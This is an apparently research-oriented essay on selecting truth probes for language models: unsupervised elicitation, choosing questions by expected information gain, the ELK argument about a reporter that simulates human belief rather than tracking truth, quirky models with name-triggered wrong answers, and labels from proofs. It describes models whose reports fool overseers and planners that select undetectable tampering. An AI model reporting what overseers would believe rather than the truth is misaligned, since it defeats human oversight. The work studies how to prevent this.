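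The first challenge was a prominent feature unrelated to truth. For each math problem, the model received one correct solution and one incorrect one, and the prompt included a statement that a professor favored one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution shifted most results by less than five points, and a different tense shifted most by less than two, presumably because these features are less prominent in the model.

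Naturally occurring features caused more trouble. The researchers asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. For almost every method, the answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. Weighted voting over principal components had been the only method that did not follow political leaning on the political statements, but it did not help with the comments. A user without labels for the hard task could not know which method to trust.

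Canavan and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which was the weighted vote. The other is fully unsupervised. It adds probes to the vote one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current vote on more than half of the examples. In the weighted vote, each probe's weight depends on how well it ranks true statements above false ones on the easy dataset. A probe that ranks them correctly 90% of the time gets about 20 times the weight of one that does so 60% of the time. But in a pool with one such probe and 127 of the weaker ones, the best probe gets only about 14% of the total weight. Choosing it outright would be better if accuracy on the easy questions is a reliable guide to the right probe, and worse otherwise.

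The second remedy trains a single probe with the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. The unlabeled hard questions are meant to reveal which features are prominent in the hard task, while the easy labels rule out the irrelevant ones. Like the weighted votes, this helped in some experiments but not reliably.

The imbalanced-data challenge tested whether methods could distinguish harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware, a task fairly close to the hidden-flaw case. When 99% or 100% of the unlabeled training sequences were safe, almost every method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one at most 75% of the time. The exception was a probe trained only on the number comparisons, which did so 87% of the time in the larger model but only 67% in the smaller one.

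Labels about numbers helped to detect malware, but the dataset makes this result hard to interpret. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could do well partly by detecting which model wrote the commands. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also attribute the poor results on balanced data to prominent irrelevant features such as answer length.

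Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the math problems, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right. The researchers had expected it to do worse, because a set with only one kind of solution should give the probe little to separate.

The last challenge mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the math and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the math solutions:

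½ Var(math) / (½ Var(math) + ½ Var(opinions) + ¼ (difference in means)²)

The measure is close to 100% if all the opinions get the same intermediate score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked correct math solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. If the two means are equal, a value of 60% implies that the opinion scores still have 82% of the standard deviation of the math scores.

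The causes differed between methods. CCS mostly separated math from politics, while bootstrapped prompting classified all the liberal opinions as correct. This is a problem for Burns's idea of recognizing the human-belief feature by its uncertainty on questions beyond human knowledge, because a probe can be confident even on questions that have no correct answer.

Canavan and colleagues did not test choosing one candidate with a few trusted labels from the hard task, the procedure that Burns's proposal most directly suggests. Their political statements would suit such a test because they have two kinds of label. A researcher could take the principal components as candidates, find statements that the components classify differently, and reveal five or ten correctness labels at a time. Scoring the chosen component on the remaining statements would show how many labels the choice takes, and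 whether any single component tracks correctness well enough to be worth choosing.

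## Finding questions on which the candidates disagree

Canavan and colleagues' political statements already have separate labels for correctness and leaning, so statements on which the two labels differ are easy to find. Candidates from a real search come without descriptions, so a researcher first has to find out where they disagree.

Researchers have studied this problem since the early 1990s in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples people label. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained several learners on the same data and then chose the question on which the learners disagreed most. One of their two test problems was the high-low game, in which the learner locates a hidden threshold by asking whether particular numbers lie above or below it.

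Suppose the threshold is between 0 and 1, and earlier answers have narrowed it down to an interval of width 0.01. A random number falls inside that interval only 1% of the time, and the answer for any other number is already known. But a number on which two committee members disagree always falls inside it. Each question chosen this way therefore provides information, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

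### Scoring a question

The simplest score, vote entropy, depends only on how many candidates answer "yes". *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists it among the main measures of disagreement in a committee. If a share s of the candidates answers "yes", the vote entropy is

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

It is zero when all the candidates agree and one bit when they split evenly.

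Expected information gain also takes the candidates' confidence into account. Let pᵢ be candidate i's output, which we treat as the probability that a trusted label would be "yes" if that candidate were the right one. If all the candidates are equally likely to be right, the score is

H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

The first term measures how uncertain the label is now. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if we knew which candidate was right. The difference is how much we expect to learn about the candidates from the label. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) notes that when every candidate gives a definite answer, the second term is zero and the rule amounts to the adaptive halving described earlier.

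The table scores three questions against four candidates with invented outputs.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Vote entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 8,051 a prime number? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Would a penny dropped from a skyscraper kill a pedestrian? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Is a hot dog a sandwich? | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

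Vote entropy ranks the hot dog and the penny equally. Expected information gain ranks the hot dog last, because all four candidates are nearly undecided about it and a label would hardly favor any of them. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give a similar example from 20 Questions. Whether a mystery person prefers thrash metal to death metal is very uncertain, but it would be almost as uncertain if we knew who the person was. Asking about it therefore provides only about 0.01 bits of expected information, compared with 0.80 bits for asking whether the person is European.

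The scores change after every label. If the trusted answer about the penny is "no", which is correct, the probabilities of C and D each rise from 25% to 47.5%, while those of A and B each fall to 2.5%. The score of the question about 8,051 then rises from 0.56 to 0.71 bits, because it separates the two leading candidates. Rescoring also prevents a researcher from using ten labels on ten versions of the same question.

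The rule scores only the next question, so it may miss a better sequence, but it still does better than asking at random. Li and colleagues trained a language model to imitate question-asking programs on three kinds of puzzle. The model consistently did better when the programs it imitated chose questions by expected information gain rather than at random.

### Where the questions come from

The easiest method is to run an existing pool of unlabeled questions through all the candidates and sort the questions by a disagreement score. Lee and colleagues did this in Diversify and Disambiguate, where the score is the sum of the differences between each pair of candidates' outputs. For the three questions in the table, the sums are 2.7, 3.6 and 0.4, which rank the questions in the same order as expected information gain.

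A large pool can reveal rare disagreements. If two candidates differ on one question in 1,000, a pool of 100,000 should contain about 100 such questions. If the pool contains none, we can be 95% confident that the candidates differ on fewer than about three in 100,000 questions like those in the pool. For most purposes, we can then treat them as one candidate.

If the pool contains too few disagreements, a language model can write more questions. In Choudhury and colleagues' version of 20 Questions, the program keeps a list of possible answers, prompts a language model for questions that would divide the list into roughly balanced parts, and poses the one with the highest expected information gain. On average, this raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the same models to play. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a similar prompt to request up to 15 yes-or-no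 questions that split a list of animals roughly in half.

Truth probes would require a different prompt, because a language model can't interpret a list of probe weights the way it can a list of animals. The researcher could show the model some questions on which the candidates disagree and some similar ones on which they agree, and ask for more of the first kind. The researcher would then run the probes on the new questions and add those that produce disagreement to the next prompt. If these all involved, say, negation or popular myths, that would also suggest how the candidates differ.

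Both methods find only questions that a person or a language model would write. Optimization can produce other texts by changing a text step by step so that one probe's output rises and another's falls. This is harder for text than for images, because a word can't change by a small amount. The usual solution is to use the model's gradients to estimate which word replacements would help, try some of them, and keep the best.

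*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved on this method. Its search first builds several promising prompts word by word, then refines them separately so that they don't all end up as variants of one prompt. Its prompts activated the target feature more strongly than the standard gradient method's did for 70% of the 486 features tested in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

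Cardoso and colleagues also searched for prompts that activate two features at once. One prompt they found contained the phrase "Stark magnet", which combined a feature for Marvel films with one for magnets. The search failed for some pairs because no text could activate both features at the same position. Separating two truth probes would require a prompt that activates one and suppresses the other, which may be impossible if the probes are near-duplicates.

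### Controversial stimuli

The closest experimental precedent comes from research on human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to know which of nine digit classifiers was most like human perception. Ordinary handwritten digits were little help because the classifiers agreed on nearly all of them. The researchers therefore started from random noise and optimized images until one classifier detected, say, a 7 and no 3 while another detected a 3 and no 7. The score of an image is the smallest of four numbers:

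min(p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7))

Taking the minimum means that both classifiers must be confident for an image to score highly. The researchers kept only images that scored at least 0.75. For two yes-or-no probes, the corresponding score is min(p_A, 1 − p_B), which is 0.95 for A and C on the penny question and 0.55 for A and B on the hot dog question. The researchers regarded expected information gain as the ideal score but found it too hard to compute for complex image models. For a few probes with two possible answers, computing expected information gain takes one line of arithmetic.

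Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Over the full set, a classifier that learns what images of each digit look like predicted their ratings best, and most of the classifiers that learn only to assign labels did significantly worse. The label-only classifiers did better on the ordinary digits alone, so a test without controversial images would have favored the wrong kind of classifier.

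Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, repeated the experiment with text. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned. On random pairs, the models did not differ significantly in how well they matched people's answers, and even a table of how often words follow one another did quite well.

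The researchers then selected pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed. For example, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while another model favored the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair. On the selected pairs, GPT-2 still predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa, and six of the nine models scored significantly below the maximum that agreement among people allowed.

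Synthesized pairs separated the models further. The search replaced one word at a time from a vocabulary of 29,157, lowering the sentence's probability under one model without lowering it under the other. On these pairs, the three weakest models predicted people's choices less than half the time. The random pairs had not revealed such a large gap between the models.

These experiments support the first half of the procedure, finding the disagreements. The second half, settling them by human judgment, carries over less easily to truth probes. Human judgment was the right standard in the experiments because the question was which model resembled people. For truth probes, it would tend to favor the human-belief feature.

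### Hand-built disagreements between truth probes

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to search automatically for inputs that separate truth probes. Researchers have instead designed such inputs by hand, as Canavan and colleagues did with their political statements.

Poulis and colleagues designed a series of statements that require more and more steps to check. Besides the reversal under negation described earlier, they found that probes generalized poorly to statements that require counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. People can easily check such statements, so trusted labels on them would be good for eliminating candidates that track something simpler than truth.

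*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is closer to the choice between truth and human belief. It uses false claims that people in some past era believed. A probe that separates these claims from ones considered false even then is nearly orthogonal to the truth probe. Past misconceptions are therefore a promising source of questions on which the candidates disagree, and people today can label them. According to the same paper, however, truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and an old misconception can sound plausible.

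Hand-built sets test only the differences their designers thought of. An automatic search over the same probes, starting with these statements as its pool, could show whether the highest-scoring disagreements include any that the designers did not intend.

### Filtering out bad questions

A high-scoring question may not be worth labeling, because the candidates can disagree on it for no meaningful reason. This is especially likely when the text is produced by optimization. When Golan and colleagues optimized images to separate two label-only digit classifiers, people mostly saw no digit in them. That counted against both classifiers, because human judgment was the standard. But a meaningless question has no correct answer, so it can't count for or against a truth probe.

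Text behaves the same way. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) explains that prompts optimized only to activate a feature are gibberish, because fluent language is a tiny part of all possible text. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, therefore measure cross-entropy, which is higher when a language model finds the text harder to predict. They keep text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. Lower values often indicate repetition. On a sample of texts, this measure had a 0.94 correlation with people's ratings of fluency.

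Questions need checks beyond fluency, since Cardoso and colleagues found that penalizing unlikely text made optimized prompts no easier for people to interpret. For truth probes, one check is whether each candidate at least roughly obeys the negation rule on the question. Another is to rewrite the question in plain English and run the probes again. If the disagreement disappears, it depended on the odd wording rather than the question's content.

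Candidates can also disagree because a question is ambiguous. Expected information gain filters out "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" only because the candidates are uncertain about it. It could miss the question if they gave confident answers that reflected different definitions of "sandwich". This is a realistic concern, because Canavan and colleagues' probes were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. A safer filter is to ask several people separately what evidence would settle the question, and to discard it if their answers conflict. The hot dog question would fail this test, but "Does New York's sales tax law treat hot dogs as sandwiches?" would pass.

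Poor calibration can produce disagreements even between probes that track the same feature. If two probes give every question the same raw score, but the cutoff for "yes" is 0 for one and 0.3 for the other, they will disagree on every question that scores between 0 and 0.3. In the digit experiment, Golan and colleagues first adjusted each classifier's outputs with a slope and an intercept fitted on ordinary images, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. A researcher could fit the same adjustment for probes on easy labeled questions, and should then keep only disagreements where both probes' adjusted probabilities are well away from 0.5.

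The hardest problem is that the highest-scoring questions may be ones nobody can answer, as in the hidden-flaw case. The score should therefore account for the chance that the trusted label is wrong. The table shows the expected information, in bits, from one label when the candidates give definite answers and labeling errors are random.

| Chance that the label is wrong | Even split | Three-to-one split | Seven-to-one split |
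|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A question that splits the candidates seven to one and whose answer is certain provides slightly more information than one that splits them evenly but has a 10% chance of being answered wrongly. It therefore makes sense to limit the search to questions that somebody can answer reliably before ranking them by how well they separate the candidates.

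The experiment with sentence pairs suggests how strong this trade-off is. At least nine out of ten people agreed on 52% of the random pairs but on only 37% of the selected controversial ones. But they agreed on 60% of the pairs in which both sentences were synthesized, even though those pairs separated the models best. A wider search can therefore sometimes find questions that are both more informative and easier to judge. Agreement is still a poor guide to reliability on questions like the one about the penny, where many labelers may share a misconception.

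## Why answers that people can check may not decide

Researchers who ask only questions that people can answer reliably will avoid most wrong labels, but they may also exclude every question on which the truth feature and the human-belief feature differ. Christiano and colleagues made this argument in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

### Two reporters for one vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and devices controlled by an AI system. The system's predictor takes the first part of a video and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

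People train the reporter on scenarios they fully understand. In these, a weak AI operates the vault, and when it tampers with the camera, it is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault with plans nobody can follow.

This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reads what the predictor represents about the diamond. For example, if the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for a diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The direct translator corresponds to the truth feature and the human simulator to the human-belief feature. The table shows how each reporter answers the question about the diamond.

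| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hangs a torn photo in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | A photo with a visible tear | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera flawless fake footage, then takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

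People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. The same reasoning applies far beyond vaults. A person's label is whatever that person concludes, so a perfect human simulator of that person always matches it. The direct translator matches it only when it is right, so a correct label can't distinguish the two reporters and a wrong one counts against the direct translator.

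The fourth case may be rare among ordinary plans, but a planner that selects plans with good reports will make it common. Suppose ten plans out of 10,000 lead to a theft while the footage shows the diamond safe, and each of the others carries some visible risk to the diamond. A planner that relies on the human simulator will choose one of the ten.

### Three grades of human belief

The person in this argument could be a passer-by or a specialist with a month to investigate, so a model may contain several human-belief features. A popular-belief feature tracks what people say now. An expert-belief feature tracks what a specialist would say right after reading the question. A checked-belief feature tracks what the specialist would conclude after the best available check.

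| Question | Popular belief | Expert belief | Checked belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would a penny dropped from a skyscraper kill a pedestrian? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is this program flawed? (A week of testing would expose the flaw.) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is this program flawed? (No available test would expose the flaw.) | No | No | No | Yes |

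A correct label on the penny question rules out the popular-belief feature, and a week of testing on the first program rules out the expert-belief feature. The checked-belief feature fits both labels, and it will fit every other label the check produces because it predicts the check's outcome.

Christiano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by improving the source of the labels step by step. They first supposed that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what happened. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploit number 9, while an observer looks for signs of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds none. The operator's label then counts against a reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion, but not against one that predicts what the observer would conclude after looking for signs of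 all 100.

AI assistants could then help people discover new weaknesses, and labels based on those discoveries would eliminate that reporter too, but not one that predicts what people would conclude with the assistants' help. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on, say, a property of transistors that neither people nor their assistants understand. Christiano and colleagues find such gaps in understanding plausible because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. For example, predicting how a protein folds may take less computation than explaining why it folds that way.

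Labels based on a secret may not help either. An operator can encrypt a message that no observer could decode, but if the predictor can't decode it, the direct translator will get the answer wrong too. A useful label concerns something the model represents but the simulated check would miss. Such a label has to come from outside that check, for example from a machine-checked proof that the specialist did not have.

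A probe for the checked-belief feature could still be useful, since it might predict in a second what a week of testing would find. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that a human simulator can exceed human-level performance, because it predicts what people would expect to see with whatever superhuman tools they have. But the simulator would not reveal the flaw in the last row of the table, and it is only one of many agents that a model might simulate.

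### Mistaken labels

A mistaken label breaks the tie in favor of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they expected a training method that really favors the direct translator to tolerate a few errors. Suppose the method subtracts one point from a reporter's score for each label it contradicts, and gives the direct translator a three-point advantage for some other reason, such as simplicity. The direct translator still wins if two labels are wrong, but loses if four are.

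They also suggested ways to reduce the errors. Trainers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that it is worse than an alternative. Another AI could point out how a label might be wrong, and the trainers could discard the label if the person then became unsure. Trainers could also recheck any label with an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers to difficult questions.

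Such care is easier to take when the choice requires only a few labels. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, ten labels are all correct about 90% of the time, whereas 10,000 labels contain about 100 errors. But even careful checking removes only the mistakes that people can find.

In an experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, prompting a model with people's labels worked less well than a method that used no labels. The researchers chose a task on which pretrained models are much better than people. Five annotators labeled 53.8% of the training examples and 60% of the test examples correctly. The label-free method reached 80% accuracy, which matched the result with correct labels. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so a consistency check would not have revealed the errors. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned the annotators' particular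 mistakes, though, since labels so close to chance would give any method little information.

### How well the human-belief feature has to fit

The two-reporter argument assumes a perfect human simulator, and a real model may not contain one. If a human-belief feature gets 5% of checkable questions wrong and the truth feature gets none, labels for a few dozen randomly chosen checkable questions will usually reveal the difference. But a model that learned mainly from human writing may represent expert belief more cleanly than truth, in which case correct labels on easy questions would favor the expert-belief feature.

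Past misconceptions can supply more informative labels, but they separate truth only from beliefs that experts have since corrected. For much of the 20th century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and diet, but they now attribute most of them to a bacterium and certain painkillers. A question about ulcers can therefore rule out a feature that tracks what experts believed in 1970, but not one that tracks what experts believe today. The same is true of any misconception a researcher could list, because someone must already have discovered the error.

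Today's models may not contain an accurate checked-belief feature, because predicting text often requires knowing what people believe but rarely requires knowing what a week of testing would find in a particular program. If models represent only popular and expert belief well, labels from careful checks can rule out the features for both. This argument is weaker for a model whose training rewards depend on such checks, because predicting their results would help it earn rewards.

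### Whether simplicity favors the truth

If both reporters match every label, which one training produces depends on the training method's other biases. Christiano and colleagues considered several biases that might favor the direct translator, and looked for a case where each would fail.

Simplicity is the most natural of these, but it may favor a direct translator less as the predictor grows. A direct translator only has to locate a few concepts inside the predictor, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the complexity of human reasoning is fixed, and the translation may become more complicated with a larger predictor.

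They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor represents every cell. People see only how many cells are on in each block of a million, and they explain the counts with a short list of objects and how those objects behave. The direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the object's size. A rule such as "this object moves diagonally" stays about the same length as the object grows. If the objects are large enough, simulating the people is simpler than translating directly.

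A preference for fast reporters has a similar weakness. Looking up the diamond should take less time than simulating a person's reasoning, but searching a predictor with ten trillion variables could take longer than simulating a person on an easy question. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful, because simulation might be slower on a training set with hard enough questions. Those questions would have to be hard for the simulator without being too hard for the direct translator, as the encrypted message is.

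They also considered favoring reporters that read variables the predictor computes early. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, whereas the human simulator seems to need the finished video. But if a thief first rigs the camera flawlessly and only later decides whether to steal, what people will believe is settled before that decision, so a reporter that stops early can answer "yes" too soon.

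Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, since a human simulator would work with many, while a direct translator depends on the details of one. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsensical answers if they differ from what it expects.

Consistency checks, the kind of constraint Burns wanted to add, have a related problem. People might compare two nearly identical thefts, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, and become suspicious if the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever comparisons people can make. Christiano and colleagues called their argument on this point far from watertight.

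The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could satisfy this rule by using the state as a source of random numbers. It would pick one situation that a person watching the video would consider possible, and answer as if it were real.

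These replies show that a preference can fail, but not that it usually would. Christiano estimated that there is perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

A linear probe cannot simulate a person, so it can only read a human-belief feature that the model has already computed. Christiano and colleagues point out that a good predictor needs a model of people anyway. If truth and human belief each occupy one direction, a probe for either has the same number of weights and takes the same time to run. Restricting the search to simple probes therefore excludes reporters that simulate a person from scratch, but it does not help choose between these two directions.

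### Easy labels on hard questions

Experiments can partly answer whether easy labels carry over in practice. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by finetuning eight pretrained models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a systematically wrong rule when it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition problems adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the models trained on them accept 37 + 15 = 62 and reject 52 when the prompt contains his name.

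Mallen and colleagues trained probes with correct labels on the easiest quarter of the questions, always with Alice in the prompt. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The table shows how several features would classify correct sums.

| Feature | Alice: 37 + 15 = 52 | Alice: 4,713 + 2,868 = 7,581 | Bob: 4,713 + 2,868 = 7,581 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True | True | True |
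| What the model will output | True | True | False |
| Bob's rule | False | False | False |
| A belief that fails only on hard sums | True | False | False |

The training labels eliminate Bob's rule, but they can't separate truth from what the model is about to output. Even so, probes from the middle layers mostly tracked the truth on Bob's questions. The best method, a supervised probe that reads both halves of each contrast pair, ranked true cases above false ones 79% of the time. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers ranked them correctly 53% of the time, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's questions reached 87% on her hard questions. The easy labels therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two probes. The share was 89% when the training questions were not limited to easy ones, so training only on easy questions lowered it only moderately. The share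 was also higher for more capable pretrained models.

Probes from later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the training questions. This rule requires no labels on hard questions.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions from both characters, even with Alice's labels to orient it. This counts against the idea that unsupervised search should benefit from including questions nobody can answer. CCS was also sensitive to wording. In one model, mixing at least ten prompt templates reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 67% to about zero, while the supervised contrast-pair probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

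These results are good evidence that labels on easy questions can find a truth feature that persists when the model's output is wrong. They do not test the two-reporter argument, because none of the models was finetuned to have the belief in the table's last row, a limitation Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. Their models gave wrong answers in response to a name in the prompt, on easy and hard questions alike, whereas a human-belief feature would differ from the truth only on questions nobody can check. A closer test would finetune a model to answer small sums correctly and large ones by a wrong rule, whatever name appears in the prompt. Researchers could then train probes on the small sums and see whether the probes follow the truth or the wrong rule on the large ones.

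Newer tests are less favorable to easy labels, although they also leave this gap open. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on counting statements about two cities, it ranked true five-city statements above false ones only 57% of the time, while a probe trained on the five-city statements did so 82% of the time. The activations clearly contained information about the right answer, but training on the easier labels did not teach the probe to use it. People can check both kinds of statement, so human belief does not explain this failure.

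In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on the answers of thousands of models. Neither training language models on easy questions nor training them on hard ones consistently improved their performance across the whole range of difficulty.

When the hard questions are beyond human knowledge, a failure of this kind may go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody would have labeled examples of such violations to test it on, so its users might not discover that it fails until after serious harm.

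## Questions whose answers can be computed or proved

Some questions can be given trusted labels without relying on anyone's judgment. A researcher can build a problem around an answer chosen in advance, use a computer to work through every case, run a program to see what it does, or use a proof checker to verify a proof that nobody has read. These labels can be correct even where every expert would answer wrongly, so they can separate the truth feature from one that tracks expert belief.

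Questions whose answers can be computed or proved are useful only if the probed model could have learned or worked out the answers, since a correct label can count against the truth feature when the model is guessing.

| Source of the label | What needs trust | Cost per label | Could the model know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem built backwards | The builder and some simple arithmetic | Far below a cent | Only if the problem is fairly small |
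| Exhaustive computation | The program that did the search, and the rules it used | Almost nothing once the search is done | Often for short solutions, rarely for long ones |
| Running a program | The computer and the programming language | Usually below a cent | Yes, for short programs |
| Proof checker | The checker, its axioms and the translation into formal language | Little for routine statements, thousands of dollars for famous ones | Perhaps only after working through a proof |

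### Problems built backwards

A question writer can multiply two prime numbers and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3. The writer already knows the answer, but everyone else has to factor the product. For 8,051, which is 83 × 97, the answer is "yes".

Choosing the size of the problem is difficult. A model can probably factor 8,051, but a person can do that by hand. If the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, the model probably can't factor it either. Useful questions are between these extremes, and the model may need to write out its reasoning before its activations contain the answer. In that case, a researcher should apply the probes after the reasoning, not to the question alone.

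Factoring questions are also a slow way to rule out the human-belief feature, because people have no opinion about the last digit of an unknown factor. A probe for that feature might do no better than chance. It would get ten such questions right about once in a thousand tries, so ten labels would almost certainly eliminate it. On questions where people are confidently wrong, a single label can be enough.

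We can build questions of that kind backwards too. The 3-SAT problem gives a list of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches, and at least one of the three has to be in its specified position. The question is whether any setting of the switches meets all the rules. A random rule excludes one eighth of the settings, so with 20 switches and 140 random rules, the expected number of settings that survive is

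2²⁰ × (7/8)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008

Fewer than 1% of such lists therefore have a solution, and an informed person who looks only at the totals should answer "no". But a builder can pick a secret setting first and keep only the rules it satisfies, so the answer is "yes". Mixing these lists with ordinary unsolvable ones prevents a probe that always outputs "yes" from passing. The prompt shouldn't mention the secret settings, because a person who knew about them would no longer guess "no".

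### Exhaustive computation

An endgame tablebase lists every chess position with a small number of pieces, along with the result of perfect play. Programs build it by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards one move at a time. The existing tables cover several hundred trillion positions with up to seven pieces. Building them took a great deal of computation, but looking up a position takes almost none.

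Tablebases have corrected expert opinion. For more than a century, chess authorities believed that a knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. Any model trained on chess writing since then can represent the corrected result as expert belief. But tablebases also contain trillions of positions that nobody has discussed. A researcher could show strong players a sample of these, record their verdicts, and keep the positions they misjudge.

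The researcher can test whether the model has the relevant knowledge by having it play the position against the tablebase. A model that keeps winning positions that experts call drawn has that knowledge in some form. Like MuZero, though, it may be able to win without representing whether the sentence "White can win" is true. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, and we have little reason to expect a language model to recognize those. The question also has to specify whether the 50-move rule applies, because that rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

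### Running a program

In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` evaluates to false because the computer stores rounded binary versions of these numbers. Many people would expect it to be true, but most programmers know it is false, so the label rules out a feature that tracks popular belief but not one that tracks programmers' beliefs. Code whose comments misdescribe what it does could mislead programmers too, and running it would still give the right label.

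Running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tries. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take 585 years. Tests can also support a general statement that is false. For example, n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 have no common factor above 1 for any positive whole number n until n reaches a certain 52-digit number, and no computer could try that many cases one by one. A computer can verify this exception instantly, so the general statement can be labeled false. That label counts against a feature that tracks what people would conclude from extensive testing. This example is well known, so a real test would need a new one.

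For the hidden-flaw case, a trusted programmer could plant a flaw in a large program, confirm it by running the program on an input that triggers it, and keep that input secret. Reviewers without the input would probably miss the flaw. It is harder to get a trusted label saying that a program has no flaws, since failing to find any doesn't prove there are none.

### Proof checkers

A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the checker tests whether a proof establishes a formal statement from the given definitions and the permitted axioms. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, so the label would be independent of the probed model even if that model wrote the proof.

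The label can also be available before anyone understands the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the results released that day so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI system.

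People still have to check that each formal statement matches the question in English. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the same release, which covered 372 open problems, and reported that nobody had yet done this. The check should be easy for some results, such as the one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition.

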